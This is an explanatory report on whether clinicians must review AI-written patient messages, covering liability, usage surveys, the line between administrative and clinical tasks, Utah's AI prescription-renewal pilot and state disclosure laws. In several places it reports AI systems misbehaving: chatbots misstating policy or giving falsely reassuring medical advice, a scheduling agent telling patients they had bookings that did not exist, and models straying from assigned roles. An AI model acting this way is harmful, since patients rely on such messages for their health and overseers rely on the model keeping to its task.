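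The better version of this claim is that a clinician can ask the patient for information missing from the record, which the AI drafts in the study by Seegmiller and colleagues seldom did. But that does little to support a review in which the clinician only checks a finished draft for mistakes, and developers may get the software to ask better questions.

### The same error across many patients

A nurse who is wrong about dizziness misleads only the patients who reach her, but software with the same fault can mislead similar patients at every hospital that runs it until someone notices and corrects it. Hartford, Novant and Atlantic Health all chose K Health's chatbot, so a fault in its basic design could affect patients in several states at once.

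This is a good reason to check software more thoroughly than one would check a single nurse, but not to be stricter with a hospital than with OpenAI, whose chatbot answers far more people.

It also doesn't clearly favour reading every message in advance, because clinicians can find recurring errors by reading a sample. If a fault affected one conversation in 100, clinicians who read 20 random conversations a day, as Hartford planned, would have about a 94% chance of seeing it within two weeks. But if the chatbot handled 500 conversations a day, about 70 patients would have received the bad advice by then. Review before delivery could have spared many of them, provided the reviewers recognised the fault.

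Some errors don't recur in the same form. In the NHS medication study, the same record often produced different results when the researchers ran it again. Checking a sample of answers is much less useful against a dangerous answer that the system gives once than against an error it repeats.

### Who is liable when unreviewed advice harms a patient?

When a clinician has approved the message, an injured patient in the United States can make the familiar claim that the clinician was careless. If the clinician is an employee, the hospital is liable for what she did at work under a doctrine called respondeat superior. If she is an independent contractor, the hospital may still be liable if the patient reasonably believed she was acting on its behalf. *The law code of ChatGPT and artificial intelligence*, which explains these rules to surgeons, notes that this kind of hospital liability depends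 on first proving malpractice by an individual.

If no individual read the message, the patient would have to argue that the organisation itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the software, or that the software was a defective product. ArentFox Schiff advises that institutions that authorise AI tools have a duty to ensure the tools meet the standard of care. According to *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, a facility that lets AI decide without a doctor can be directly liable under Romanian law. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* instead places liability on the developer when a hospital uses an autonomous tool correctly, and on the clinician when the tool only assists her. If the facility and the developer can each cite a theory that blames the other, the patient may spend years finding out whom to sue.

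A clinician's involvement may protect the vendor from liability. American courts have long excused drug makers from warning patients directly if they adequately warned the prescribing doctor, known legally as a learned intermediary. Etkin and Joralemon argue that AI developers may get the same protection when a physician exercises her own judgement before any recommendation reaches the patient. The basis for that protection disappears when the software advises patients directly, and it is unsettled what kind of liability would then apply.

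A hospital that drops clinician review may increase its vendor's legal risk as well as its own, and the vendor will probably try to shift that risk back to the hospital through the contract. Mello, a health law scholar, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that hospitals can use licensing contracts to make developers bear their fair share of liability and to override disclaimers that shift it to users. She added that patients who feel poorly informed about the use of AI can add an informed consent claim to a malpractice claim.

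The supervising clinician may be blamed for bad AI advice whether or not she reviews it. ArentFox Schiff warns that providers who "rubber stamp" AI assessments risk a negligence claim. Physicians in the simulated inbox study missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so a review rule would often blame someone for a mistake most of her colleagues would have made. But if her name appears on a message she never saw, the patient has been misled about who is responsible, and she may have to defend advice she didn't give.

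### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

An airline ticket dispute shows how an organisation can be held to what its chatbot says. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page on the airline's site that said the opposite. Air Canada refused the refund, and he took the company to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

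In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal applied the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline was negligent in making it, that he reasonably relied on it and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal found that the airline owed him that duty because he was its customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

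The reasoning about reliance applies well to medicine. If a traveller doesn't have to double-check an airline's chatbot, a patient probably shouldn't have to double-check the one his hospital put in its portal. The hospital would probably still be liable for the chatbot's wrong advice even if a correct leaflet were available behind a link.

Other parts of the Air Canada case apply poorly to a medical office. A decision by a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province does not bind American courts. Moffatt lost an easily calculated sum of money, whereas a patient who broke his hip would have to prove that the message, and not the drug or his age, caused the fall. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. A hospital would produce its terms of use and test results, and might persuade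 a court that it had taken reasonable care.

The ruling still weakens the claim that accountability requires clinician review, because the tribunal held Air Canada responsible without asking whether any employee had read the chatbot's answer. Review adds a specific clinician who has looked at the patient's case and whose licence is at stake. That may make her more careful, and it gives the patient an ordinary malpractice claim. An organisation could provide much of the same redress by promising in writing to treat its AI's messages as its own clinicians' advice.

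### How many people already ask a chatbot?

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, which is the figure defenders of patient-facing AI can cite most easily. It also reports that a quarter of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users ask about healthcare each week, and that over 5% of all messages are about healthcare. These are the company's own counts from anonymised messages, and they include questions about insurance and bills.

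OpenAI adds that three in five American adults had used AI for health in the previous three months. That number comes from a survey, and Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes the respondents as ChatGPT users. If so, the survey is weak evidence about adults in general.

Independent polls give lower numbers. In KFF's poll from early 2026, 32% of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, while 80% had asked a health professional. That May, KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults and found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in its June 2024 poll. Gallup, as TechTarget reports, found that 16% turn to AI chatbots for medical information. Much of the spread probably comes from how the questions were worded, since someone who once asked a chatbot about a rash may not think of it as somewhere they turn for medical information.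 Salesforce's claim that 2% of American adults used AI this way in 2024 looks like an outlier.

People have also become more confident in their own judgement. In 2024, 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell whether what a chatbot told them was true. By May 2026, 56% were confident about health information from chatbots, though 80% were confident about information from a doctor. The experiment that Etkin and Joralemon cite suggests that some of this confidence is misplaced.

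People use AI for health questions mainly because it is fast. KFF found that 65% of AI health users gave quick information or support as a major reason, while 19% cited the cost of care and 18% (38% of those under 30) cited having no regular provider or no available appointment. Sixteen percent of all adults had asked AI for help deciding whether to see a doctor or seek care, a decision where mistakes are especially dangerous.

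OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it counts as 8am to 5pm. If people asked at a steady rate around the clock, 62.5% of conversations would fall outside those hours, or about 73% if weekends counted as closed. The statistic is therefore weak evidence that people turn to ChatGPT because the doctor's office is closed, but it does show that most questions arise when an ordinary office has nobody available to review an answer.

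### Would the rule leave patients with something worse?

The strongest objection to a review rule is based on these habits. The dizzy man's office has no answer for him until Monday, so he will probably ask a chatbot about his tablet. That chatbot lacks his kidney test results and a list of his other medicines, and it can't book him an appointment. An office's own tool could have all of that information, offer him a visit the next morning and alert a nurse. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reports the hope that such a tool will be "structurally safer" because it can send patients to a local clinic or emergency room.

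The office's tool can also keep a record of the advice it gives. In an American Medical Association survey cited by Etkin and Joralemon, 29% of nearly 1,700 physicians said no patient had ever told them about using AI. Clinicians who could correct a consumer chatbot's bad advice may therefore never learn of it. If the advice came from the office's tool, the nurse could read it on Monday, unless the office had chosen a design that hides the conversation from her.

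In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) make a broader version of the argument. They compare AI use in medicine to drug use, where needle exchanges have reduced harm among people who were going to inject anyway. They argue that a total ban is probably impractical and risks driving use underground, away from institutional oversight. But their framework still requires clinicians to validate what the AI produces.

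This argument is probably right for some patients. A man who would otherwise follow ChatGPT's advice all weekend may well be better off with a tool that draws on his chart, even if no clinician checks the answer. The rule's defenders can't dismiss his case by pointing out that the office would have given him a better answer on Monday.

It applies to fewer people than it first appears to, though. Someone without a regular provider usually has no portal login, so they can't use the clinic's chatbot unless the clinic opens it to newcomers, as Amazon has done and Hartford planned to do. A review rule would also still allow instant bookings, prewritten warnings and a night nurse.

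ChatGPT is also a low standard to compare against. In a randomised study from the Oxford Internet Institute, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues asked more than 1,200 people to work through medical scenarios. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary, chatbots named the right condition in 94% of cases when the researchers gave them the full clinical details, but people who used a chatbot chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with a Google search.

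The two figures aren't directly comparable because naming an illness and deciding what to do about it are different tasks. The results were poor because users left out symptoms and the chatbots failed to ask about them. An office's tool could fill some of these gaps from the patient's chart, such as an old diagnosis or a forgotten prescription, but the chart would not include a fainting spell from that afternoon. An office that tests its software on complete written cases will therefore tend to overestimate how well its patients will do with it.

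### When a safer tool does more harm

A medical office's tool can give fewer unsafe answers than ChatGPT and still mislead more patients if they rely on it more. For example, if a consumer chatbot gives unsafe advice to 10 of every 100 people and 3 of those 10 follow it, it misleads 3 people. If the office's tool gives unsafe advice to only 5 of every 100, but 4 of those 5 follow it because it came from their doctor's office, it misleads 4. In general, a tool that gives unsafe advice half as often still misleads more patients if they are more than twice as likely to follow that advice.

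How much more often patients act on advice from a medical office than from a public chatbot is unknown. If Salesforce's threefold difference in trust carried over fully into behaviour, the office's tool would have to give unsafe advice less than a third as often as a public chatbot to do less harm. If patients treat the two much alike, as Landrum and colleagues' participants treated the AI nurse and ChatGPT, almost any improvement in safety would reduce harm.

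Reliance also helps patients when the answer is right. A man whose own hospital tells him to go to the emergency department is presumably more likely to go than one who hears it from ChatGPT. So an office should avoid lending its doctors' credibility to answers that aren't reliable enough to justify it, but it shouldn't try to make patients distrust everything it sends.

KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, which gave many of them a chance to learn of any mistakes the chatbot had made. A patient who believes he has just heard from his doctor's office has less reason to follow up, so he may not get that second opinion.

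Much therefore depends on what the tool replaces. It may be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise have followed ChatGPT, but for one who would have phoned the night nurse, it may remove a human who would have asked whether he had fallen. Before turning the tool on, an office could learn how many of its patients are in each group by asking what they did the last time they had a worrying symptom after hours.

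## Where does administrative work end and clinical interpretation begin?

Most people who want clinicians to review AI's medical advice would still let it book appointments, explain bills and give directions on its own. The American College of Physicians (2026), an association of 163,000 internists and medical students, opposes letting AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's review, but accepts that AI may help with routine administrative work. Receptionists already do this work without a clinical licence, so a clinician's approval would add little. Software can also check many administrative answers against a database, such as whether a doctor has an opening at 9:15 on Tuesday, but it can't look up whether a man's dizziness is harmless.

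### Software at the front desk

The billing function of Emmie, Epic's portal assistant, shows patients their receipts, produces itemised bills, and helps them pay or apply for financial assistance. MyChart, the portal's own website, reports that patients at Rush University System for Health had more than 3,000 conversations with it soon after launch, and that billing messages to customer service fell by 50%. HIT Consultant later reported a sustained reduction of 58%, probably also Epic's figure. Epic says Emmie also schedules appointments and can pass a patient to a live chat with staff. These vendor figures don't show that the answers were right, because messages would fall whether patients understood their bills or gave up asking.

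MUSC Health, the Medical University of South Carolina's health system, uses a voice agent called Emily to answer calls, book and change appointments, take payments and answer questions about bills and pharmacy refills. According to HealthTech's *Moving Toward a More Seamless Patient Experience With AI* (2026), MUSC tested the agent for over a year before launch, and Emily now handles more than 624,000 calls a year. Crystal Broj, the executive in charge, says in Chief Healthcare Executive's *MUSC Health works to reduce friction for patients and providers* (2026) that this is a quarter of all calls.

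In July 2026, MUSC extended Emily to its pharmacies, where it logs refill requests and sends clinical questions to pharmacy staff. Pennic (2026), in *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*, reports that Emily has handled 2.2 million successful calls since 2024. This seems inconsistent with the figure of 624,000 calls a year, which would total about 1.6 million even if Emily had started on January 1, 2024. The two counts may cover different kinds of calls, and neither comes with a definition of success or an error rate.

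*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a vendor's paper, reports an error rate for Polaris, a voice agent that makes appointments among other things. In 0.49% of the thousands of scheduling interactions audited, Polaris told patients they had a booking when they didn't. Automatic checks apparently corrected most of these errors on the spot, and a later check found the remaining 0.13% within minutes, so staff could call the patients back.

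An administrative error can do serious harm, such as when a woman with a lump in her breast waits three weeks for an appointment that doesn't exist. A clinician reading the confirmation message would not catch the error, because the message would look normal, so software needs to check that the booking exists.

### Four tests

Many messages are harder to place than a bill or a parking map. Four questions help to sort them:

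1. Does the message draw on this patient's clinical facts?
2. Does it contain a judgement that no clinician has yet made?
3. Does it tell the patient to act or to wait?
4. Could the patient notice an error before it does harm?

One way to separate administrative work from clinical interpretation is to ask whether a message uses the patient's clinical facts. This distinguishes a leaflet saying "Blood-pressure tablets can cause dizziness" from advice to a particular patient that "your tablet is probably making you dizzy." However, a bill that lists a procedure would also count as clinical under this test, even though explaining a co-payment requires no clinical training. It is worse to mistake clinical advice for administrative work. If software tells a patient to keep taking his tablets without opening his chart, the message would count as administrative, yet it is dangerous because it uses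 none of his clinical facts.

Asking whether a task requires new judgement matches how medical offices already divide work. California lets unlicensed medical assistants do many tasks, but the Medical Board of California bars them from any that "requires assessment". For example, they may measure and describe a skin-test reaction but may not interpret it. The Podiatric Medical Board of California's *Medical Assistant Information* adds that they should bring any questionable result to the physician immediately. The weakness of asking only about new judgement is that old judgements can become outdated. A doctor's instruction from March may be wrong by October, and an assistant who repeats it then gives bad advice without making a new judgement.

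One test for clinical interpretation is whether a message tells the patient to act or wait, because harm usually comes through what the patient does next. Taken literally, this test would classify "please arrive ten minutes early" as clinical and miss reassurance that contains no instruction, such as "dizziness is a common effect of this tablet". The test works better if "act" means doing something about one's health, and if the office asks what a reasonable patient would conclude from the message.

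Wrong directions are tolerable because a patient who arrives at the wrong building notices the error at once and can ask someone. But whether an error is noticed depends on the patient. Someone who has injected insulin for 20 years may spot a wrong dose that a person who started last week would take. Errors in purely administrative messages can also go unnoticed at first, as with the phantom appointment, which the patient discovers only on the day.

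### Eight messages

| Message | This patient's clinical facts? | New judgement? | Act or wait? | Could the patient notice an error in time? | Send without review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Barely | No | Attend | Often, if he knows the date | Yes |
| Explanation of a bill | Some, such as procedures | No | Pay or query it | Usually, and he can get money back | Yes |
| Standard fasting instructions before a test | No | No, if a clinician wrote them | Stop eating | Rarely | Yes, word for word, once a clinician's rule has excluded patients they don't suit |
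| The same instructions for a patient on insulin | They should | Yes, about the insulin | Stop eating | Perhaps not until her blood sugar drops | No |
| Plain-language gloss of a normal result | Yes | Yes, unless a clinician has already called it normal for this patient | Implies no action | No | Only if a clinician has done so |
| The same for a borderline result | Yes | Yes | Usually implies waiting | No | No |
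| Prescription renewal | Yes | Yes, unless a clinician has already authorised it | Keep taking the drug | Rarely | Only if a clinician has done so |
| "Your symptoms can wait until Monday" | Yes | Yes | Wait | Only by getting worse | No |

The last column mostly matches the one on new judgement. A nurse would have to review the bill if the only test were whether a message contains clinical facts, and the reminder if the only test were whether it asks for action. If messages could skip review only when errors would be noticeable, she would have to approve the fasting sheet every time, even though a clinician wrote it and thousands of patients have received the same one. The other three questions are more useful for deciding how much checking a message needs once the office knows whether it is administrative or clinical.

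Two patients may receive identical fasting instructions that are safe for only one of them. A patient who takes her usual insulin and then skips breakfast can develop dangerously low blood sugar, so instructions that suit most people could put her in hospital. Checking only the text would not reveal that it was wrong to send it to her. An office can address this without reviewing every message by having clinicians write a rule that withholds the instructions from anyone with insulin on their medication list. The rule would miss patients whose lists are out of date, so the instructions should also tell people on insulin to call before they fast.

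### Explaining a result can amount to reassurance

Laboratories label a result normal if it falls within a range for people in general, which can mislead some patients. For example, a reading of 0.4 for PSA, a protein that doctors measure to look for prostate cancer, is well within the usual range. But PSA should be almost undetectable after surgery to remove the prostate, so the same reading in a man who has had that surgery may mean that his cancer has returned. Software that describes his result as normal repeats the laboratory's label accurately but falsely reassures him.

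A narrower explanation can define a term without making a claim about the patient, as in "PSA is a protein made by the prostate, and your doctor will tell you what your number means." This is less useful to the patient, because he probably opened the message to find out whether he should worry. The problem is more obvious with a borderline result, because explaining it usefully requires saying how much the deviation matters.

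Memorial Hermann, a health system in Houston, keeps clinicians in charge of both the administrative work and the interpretation. Epic's software drafts a comment on each test result, and the clinician edits it before the patient sees it. Memorial Hermann (2026) reports that care teams have written over 55,000 messages this way. When clinicians started with the draft, they spent nine seconds less on each comment, and patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about results. These are the health system's own figures, and clinicians may have used the drafts mostly for simple results. Requiring review has often made other replies slower to write, but these figures suggest that it needn't slow down result messages, perhaps because the clinician has to look at the result anyway.

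### A scheduling bot that asks about symptoms

Suppose a patient asks a bot for an appointment and, when asked the reason, says he has had a fever for three days. Passing his answer to a nurse is administrative work, but offering him an appointment on Thursday is triage, because it involves a judgment that the fever can wait until then.

California drew this distinction for human staff long before chatbots were a concern. Under the California Health and Safety Code's *Section 1348.8* (2023), unlicensed staff on a health plan's advice line may ask about symptoms on behalf of a licensed colleague, but they may not use the answers to assess the caller or decide when a professional needs to see them. Health Plan of San Joaquin's *Provider Education* (2021) gives doctors' offices a similar rule. A receptionist may ask about a patient's condition but can't decide whether a fever needs prompt attention.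 A bot that asks about symptoms is therefore still doing administrative work until it uses the answers to assess the patient or decide when they need care.

Ignoring the answer doesn't solve the problem, because a bot that only schedules appointments can still give medical advice implicitly. If a patient reports chest pain and the bot books him for next Monday, the booking implies that his symptoms can wait until then, which is the most dangerous message in the table.

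Polaris's developers found that patients mentioned one or more symptoms in 2.74% of scheduling calls. If the same share applied to all of Emily's calls at MUSC, about 17,000 calls a year would include symptoms. In one Polaris call, a woman who wanted an appointment described falls, a blow to the head, a possible hip injury and profound weakness. The system classified the combination as high risk and transferred her to a staff member. Transferring her was surely right, but it required clinical judgement even though her request was administrative.

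Kaiser Foundation Health Plan faced the same difficulty with human staff. Ropes & Gray (2009), a law firm, describes a Californian regulator's investigation of Kaiser's call centres, where unlicensed staff answered members' calls and had to read word for word from scripts written by physicians and nurses. As soon as a caller mentioned anything medical, staff went through a list of emergency symptoms and transferred anyone who had one to a nurse. They told each caller that they were unlicensed. They had no call quotas, and managers regularly audited the calls for missed emergencies and improvised advice.

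The regulator approved the arrangement but said that in any such process, even an automated one, "it may not be possible to completely eliminate all exercise of judgment". It accepted safeguards that made such judgement less likely. An office could copy much of this for a scheduling bot, but Kaiser's staff read fixed sentences, while a language model composes new ones. The closest equivalent would use the model to understand the caller and let it answer medical remarks only with sentences that clinicians had approved.

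### Repeating a protocol and adapting it

Passing on instructions that a clinician has written for all patients, such as how to prepare for a colonoscopy, is ordinary office work. Webb's *Medical Assistants* (2017), a presentation for California's medical board, lists giving patients "information and instructions" among the tasks unlicensed assistants may do. Under a doctor's supervision, an assistant may also phone in a refill to a pharmacy if the patient's chart contains a standing order for it. CA Bridge's *FAQ* (2019) specifies that the refill must be exact, with no change to the dose, form, route, frequency or number of days.

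Generative AI may not repeat approved text exactly. A model given the colonoscopy sheet may shorten it and could drop the sentence about blood thinners. An office that wants the exact wording should have ordinary software insert the approved text, and use the model to identify which sheet the patient is asking about.

A patient's question such as "Can I have black coffee?" is safe to answer if the sheet covers coffee, but "I take my insulin with breakfast, so do I skip it?" requires someone to adapt the sheet to the patient. Putting a clinician's instructions into simpler words or another language falls between these two cases. It changes the text but shouldn't change the decision. A tester can compare the new version with the original, which is much easier than testing whether new advice is correct. This may be why Dullabh and colleagues would let AI simplify a clinician's recommendation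 on its own.

### Is a prescription renewal paperwork?

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The state commerce department's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the pilot. Its web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, calls routine renewals "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics". That description is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement quoted by Deseret News (2026), which praised the agreement as the first state-approved program to let AI "legally participate in medical decision-making".

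Doctors preferred the second description and considered it a criticism. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program, which it had learned about only after the launch. It said that each renewal, though it may look like an "innocuous task", requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because a person who keeps refilling a drug can stay on the wrong treatment for years. The American College of Physicians wrote in June that renewals are "often more clinically complex than they initially appear". The decision may depend on new symptoms, laboratory results, other illnesses or whether the patient is taking the drug, and a refill request is sometimes the first sign that someone is getting worse.

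Both sides have a point because "renewal" covers two jobs. One is the clerical work of finding the prescription, confirming the pharmacy and sending the order. The other is deciding whether the drug and dose still suit the patient. A doctor who writes a prescription with five refills makes that decision in advance for all five, so dispensing the third is administrative. Once the refills run out, someone has to make that decision again.

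The state's own documents support the doctors on this. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that Doctronic is functionally "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". It also explained what a record of dispensed drugs leaves out. If the man with the dizziness applied to renew his tablets, the record would show that he had collected them, but not that his blood pressure was now too low, and possibly not that a doctor had told him to stop taking them.

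The office proposed extra safeguards for particular drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and medical procedures, and any "yes" would send the request to a physician. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the patient would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a visit to a physician at day 90. A blood test would be unnecessary if renewal were only paperwork. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that Doctronic's chatbot already asked about symptoms, other drugs and changes in medical history, and that the Axios reporter's own request went to a doctor.

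The best argument for Utah is that human renewals are often cursory too. The office says a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent results. Pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone, and in Utah that refill can cover 30 days. Refusing or delaying renewals also does harm. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 US deaths a year are associated with patients not taking medicines as prescribed.

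This is a serious argument that renewing with limited information may be an acceptable risk. But renewal still involves judgement, since a clinician who approves a request in five seconds has made a clinical decision. The office conceded that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them, and a full record helps most in long-term illness. In the pilot's early data, physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

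The label "administrative" matters because it tends to be extended to more tasks. A Doctronic co-founder told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that prescriptions other than renewals are low-risk and follow a protocol, and gave strep throat and recurrent urinary infections as examples. These would be new prescriptions, which require a diagnosis. If following a protocol made a task administrative, much of medicine would qualify, because doctors have guidelines for most common illnesses. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah had pilots with several AI companies by October 2026.

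### Type of task or risk of harm?

An office could draw the line by type of task, letting AI handle scheduling but not interpretation. Staff can learn this rule quickly, and an auditor can apply it without knowing the patient's outcome. But the rule is crude because it ignores how much harm a mistake could do. A clinician must approve a sentence about a trivially low vitamin D level, while a bot may cancel a chemotherapy session unsupervised.

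Drawing the line by risk puts clinicians' time where it does the most good. But as with sorting drafts for review, estimating the risk of a clinical message is itself a clinical judgement. In the fasting example, the risk depends entirely on whether the patient takes insulin.

The two approaches work best together. The type of task should set the default, because the office can identify it before knowing anything about the patient. The office can then add safeguards to high-risk administrative work, such as a phone call from staff before a bot cancels a cancer treatment. Exempting some low-risk clinical messages from review may also be reasonable, but the office would then be letting AI give clinical advice and should have evidence that the advice is safe, even if it labels the messages "administrative".

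### When a conversation drifts

Many conversations involve more than one type of task, and some developers intend this, so a rule that assigns each conversation a single type won't fit them. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health assistants, gives every model the same instructions, which cover booking appointments, requesting refills, updating insurance details and recognising "red flags that require immediate medical attention". Hartford's Premkumar told HealthTech that PatientGPT may respond to a routine medication question by asking about symptoms that the patient hadn't realised were critical. He considers this the product's main advantage, and it would be for a patient with a hidden emergency. But someone who asked a simple question may then receive a triage decision.

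Products can also move from administrative to clinical work as they gain functions. Emmie began with appointments and bills, but Epic says it now helps patients "interpret the clinical information" in their accounts. For 2026, Epic also planned to have it guide patients through tasks before a visit, and Becker's Hospital Review lists medication review among them, alongside insurance capture and document signing. Recording that a patient no longer takes a drug is clerical, but telling him whether that matters is clinical interpretation. A hospital that approved Emmie for billing should therefore decide separately whether to approve each new function, which it can't do if an update adds the function automatically.

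Telling a model to stay in its role is not enough. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests whether models keep to an assigned job, such as a scheduling bot that must not give advice or interpret results. According to its subtitle, they enter the wrong chat "almost always". In *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with fixed safety rules in a scheduling agent that may not give medical advice. The agent met the safety requirements in 96.0% of safety-critical tests. That is much better, but it still failed about one test in 25, and patients using a deployed system would make a far wider variety of remarks.

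The office therefore has to check each message in a conversation, whatever the first one was about. Once a patient mentions a symptom, the software should stop writing its own answers on medical points. It can ask about emergency signs from a list that clinicians wrote, as Kaiser's staff did, and hand the conversation to a nurse with the transcript attached. If no nurse is on duty, it should say so, say when someone will reply, and give the clinicians' standard warning about when to get help sooner. It shouldn't treat the conversation as administrative again just because the patient goes back to talking about dates.

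The man with the dizziness might write, "Can I move Thursday's blood-pressure check to next month? I don't feel steady enough to drive." He has asked only for a new date, which a scheduling bot could find, but moving the visit would delay having his blood pressure measured while he is standing. The bot should leave Thursday's appointment in place and pass his message to a nurse, who can ask whether he has fainted and whether somebody else could drive him.

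## What do laws and professional bodies require?

California law lets a medical office send a patient AI-written information about his health that no clinician has read, as long as the office labels the message. But another law, which the governor signed in September 2026, prohibits the office from letting AI independently do work that requires a professional licence. Whether the office could lawfully answer the man with the dizziness on Friday night depends on how these two laws interact. In other places, it depends on various rules, many of which cover only therapy, translation or medical devices.

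### A label or a reviewer

The labelling law is the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), usually called AB 3030. It took effect on January 1, 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* (2024), and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed it as existing law in August 2026. It covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their "clinical information", meaning their health status. It does not cover scheduling, billing or other clerical matters.

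A message covered by AB 3030 must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. In Sutter Health's California test of Ask Emmie, the chatbot would presumably have to display the disclaimer throughout any chat in which it discusses a patient's medical history.

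Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law therefore encourages review without requiring it. An office that thinks a notice about AI will put patients off can pay a nurse to check each draft instead, but an office that prefers speed can send unreviewed messages with the notice. If the dizzy man opens his message on Friday and a nurse doesn't read it until Monday, it must still carry the disclaimer when he opens it.

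California's exemption for messages read by a licensed clinician can leave patients with an error and no warning that AI was involved. In the simulated inbox test, physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, which a California office could have sent without mentioning AI. UC San Diego Health avoids this problem by going beyond the law and telling patients that AI drafted the message and a physician reviewed it.

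AB 3030 also sets no minimum effort for a review, even though a nurse who approves four paragraphs in two seconds has arguably not read them. The reviewer must hold a health licence, so an unlicensed medical assistant's approval does not count. But the definition does not depend on what the licence covers, so a physical therapist's approval would apparently count even for a message about blood-pressure tablets.

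The exclusion for administrative matters also creates a gap. If a bot books a patient with chest pain for next Monday, the office could classify the confirmation as appointment scheduling and leave off the disclaimer.

Other disclosure laws cover who the advice appears to come from. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), California's AB 489, in effect since January 2026, prohibits AI developers and organisations that use their products from using wording that falsely indicates a healthcare licence. An office that signed unreviewed AI advice with a nurse's name would probably break this law. Calling the software an "AI nurse", as Landrum and colleagues did in their experiment, also looks risky. In Texas, practitioners have had to give patients conspicuous written notice of their use of AI since January 2026, according to another law firm, Akerman.

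### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois regulates AI in therapy much more strictly than California regulates AI messages in general. The state's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently, detect emotions, or interact directly with clients in any "therapeutic communication". AI may generate recommendations and treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

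Under the Illinois Act, an AI system may therefore draft a plan for the therapist to approve, but it may not discuss the plan with the client, even under the therapist's close supervision. The ban on direct interaction is broad because the Act counts reassurance in response to emotional distress as therapeutic communication. AI may still handle scheduling, billing and messages about logistics, so Illinois has also separated administrative work from clinical work.

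Unlike AB 3030, the Act applies to technology companies as well as clinics. No company may offer therapy to the public through AI on the internet unless a licensed professional conducts it. A general chatbot has a better defence than a product that calls itself a therapist, because the Act exempts public self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy.

The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its bans on certain uses of AI by therapists don't apply to a family doctor whose software drafts a reply about low mood. A hospital chatbot could still violate the separate ban on unlicensed therapy if its conversations amounted to treatment. None of these bans would apply to a reply about blood-pressure tablets.

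Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026, after Illinois and Nevada adopted restrictions in 2025. By mid-2026, 20 states had enacted AI laws affecting healthcare. Legislators may have started with therapy because the best-known allegations of harm involve mental health. In January 2026, families settled five lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and severe mental health crises.

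### Translation and the federal review rule

Federal law already requires a human to review one kind of machine-written message. When a covered healthcare organisation uses machine translation, eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review the result if accuracy is essential, if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, or if the original contains complex or technical language. Advice on whether to stop a blood-pressure drug surely meets at least one of these conditions.

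When the Department of Health and Human Services proposed the rule, it conceded that some automatic translation could cause "very serious misunderstandings", the trade publication Slator reported. The same reasoning would support review of the advice itself. But if a hospital's AI writes advice in English and then translates it into Spanish, the rule requires only that a human translator check the Spanish. The translator can confirm that both versions tell a patient to keep taking his tablets, but probably can't judge whether he should.

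The rule may not apply if the model writes its reply directly in Spanish, because there would be no English original to translate. It would be odd if a hospital could avoid review by omitting the English text that a translator could have checked the Spanish against.

The requirement also raises a question of fairness, because an office might answer English speakers within a minute but make other patients wait for a translator. The regulation requires language help to be timely as well as accurate. Prewritten emergency warnings would help, because a translator could approve them in advance in every language the office needs.

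### California's limit on independent AI

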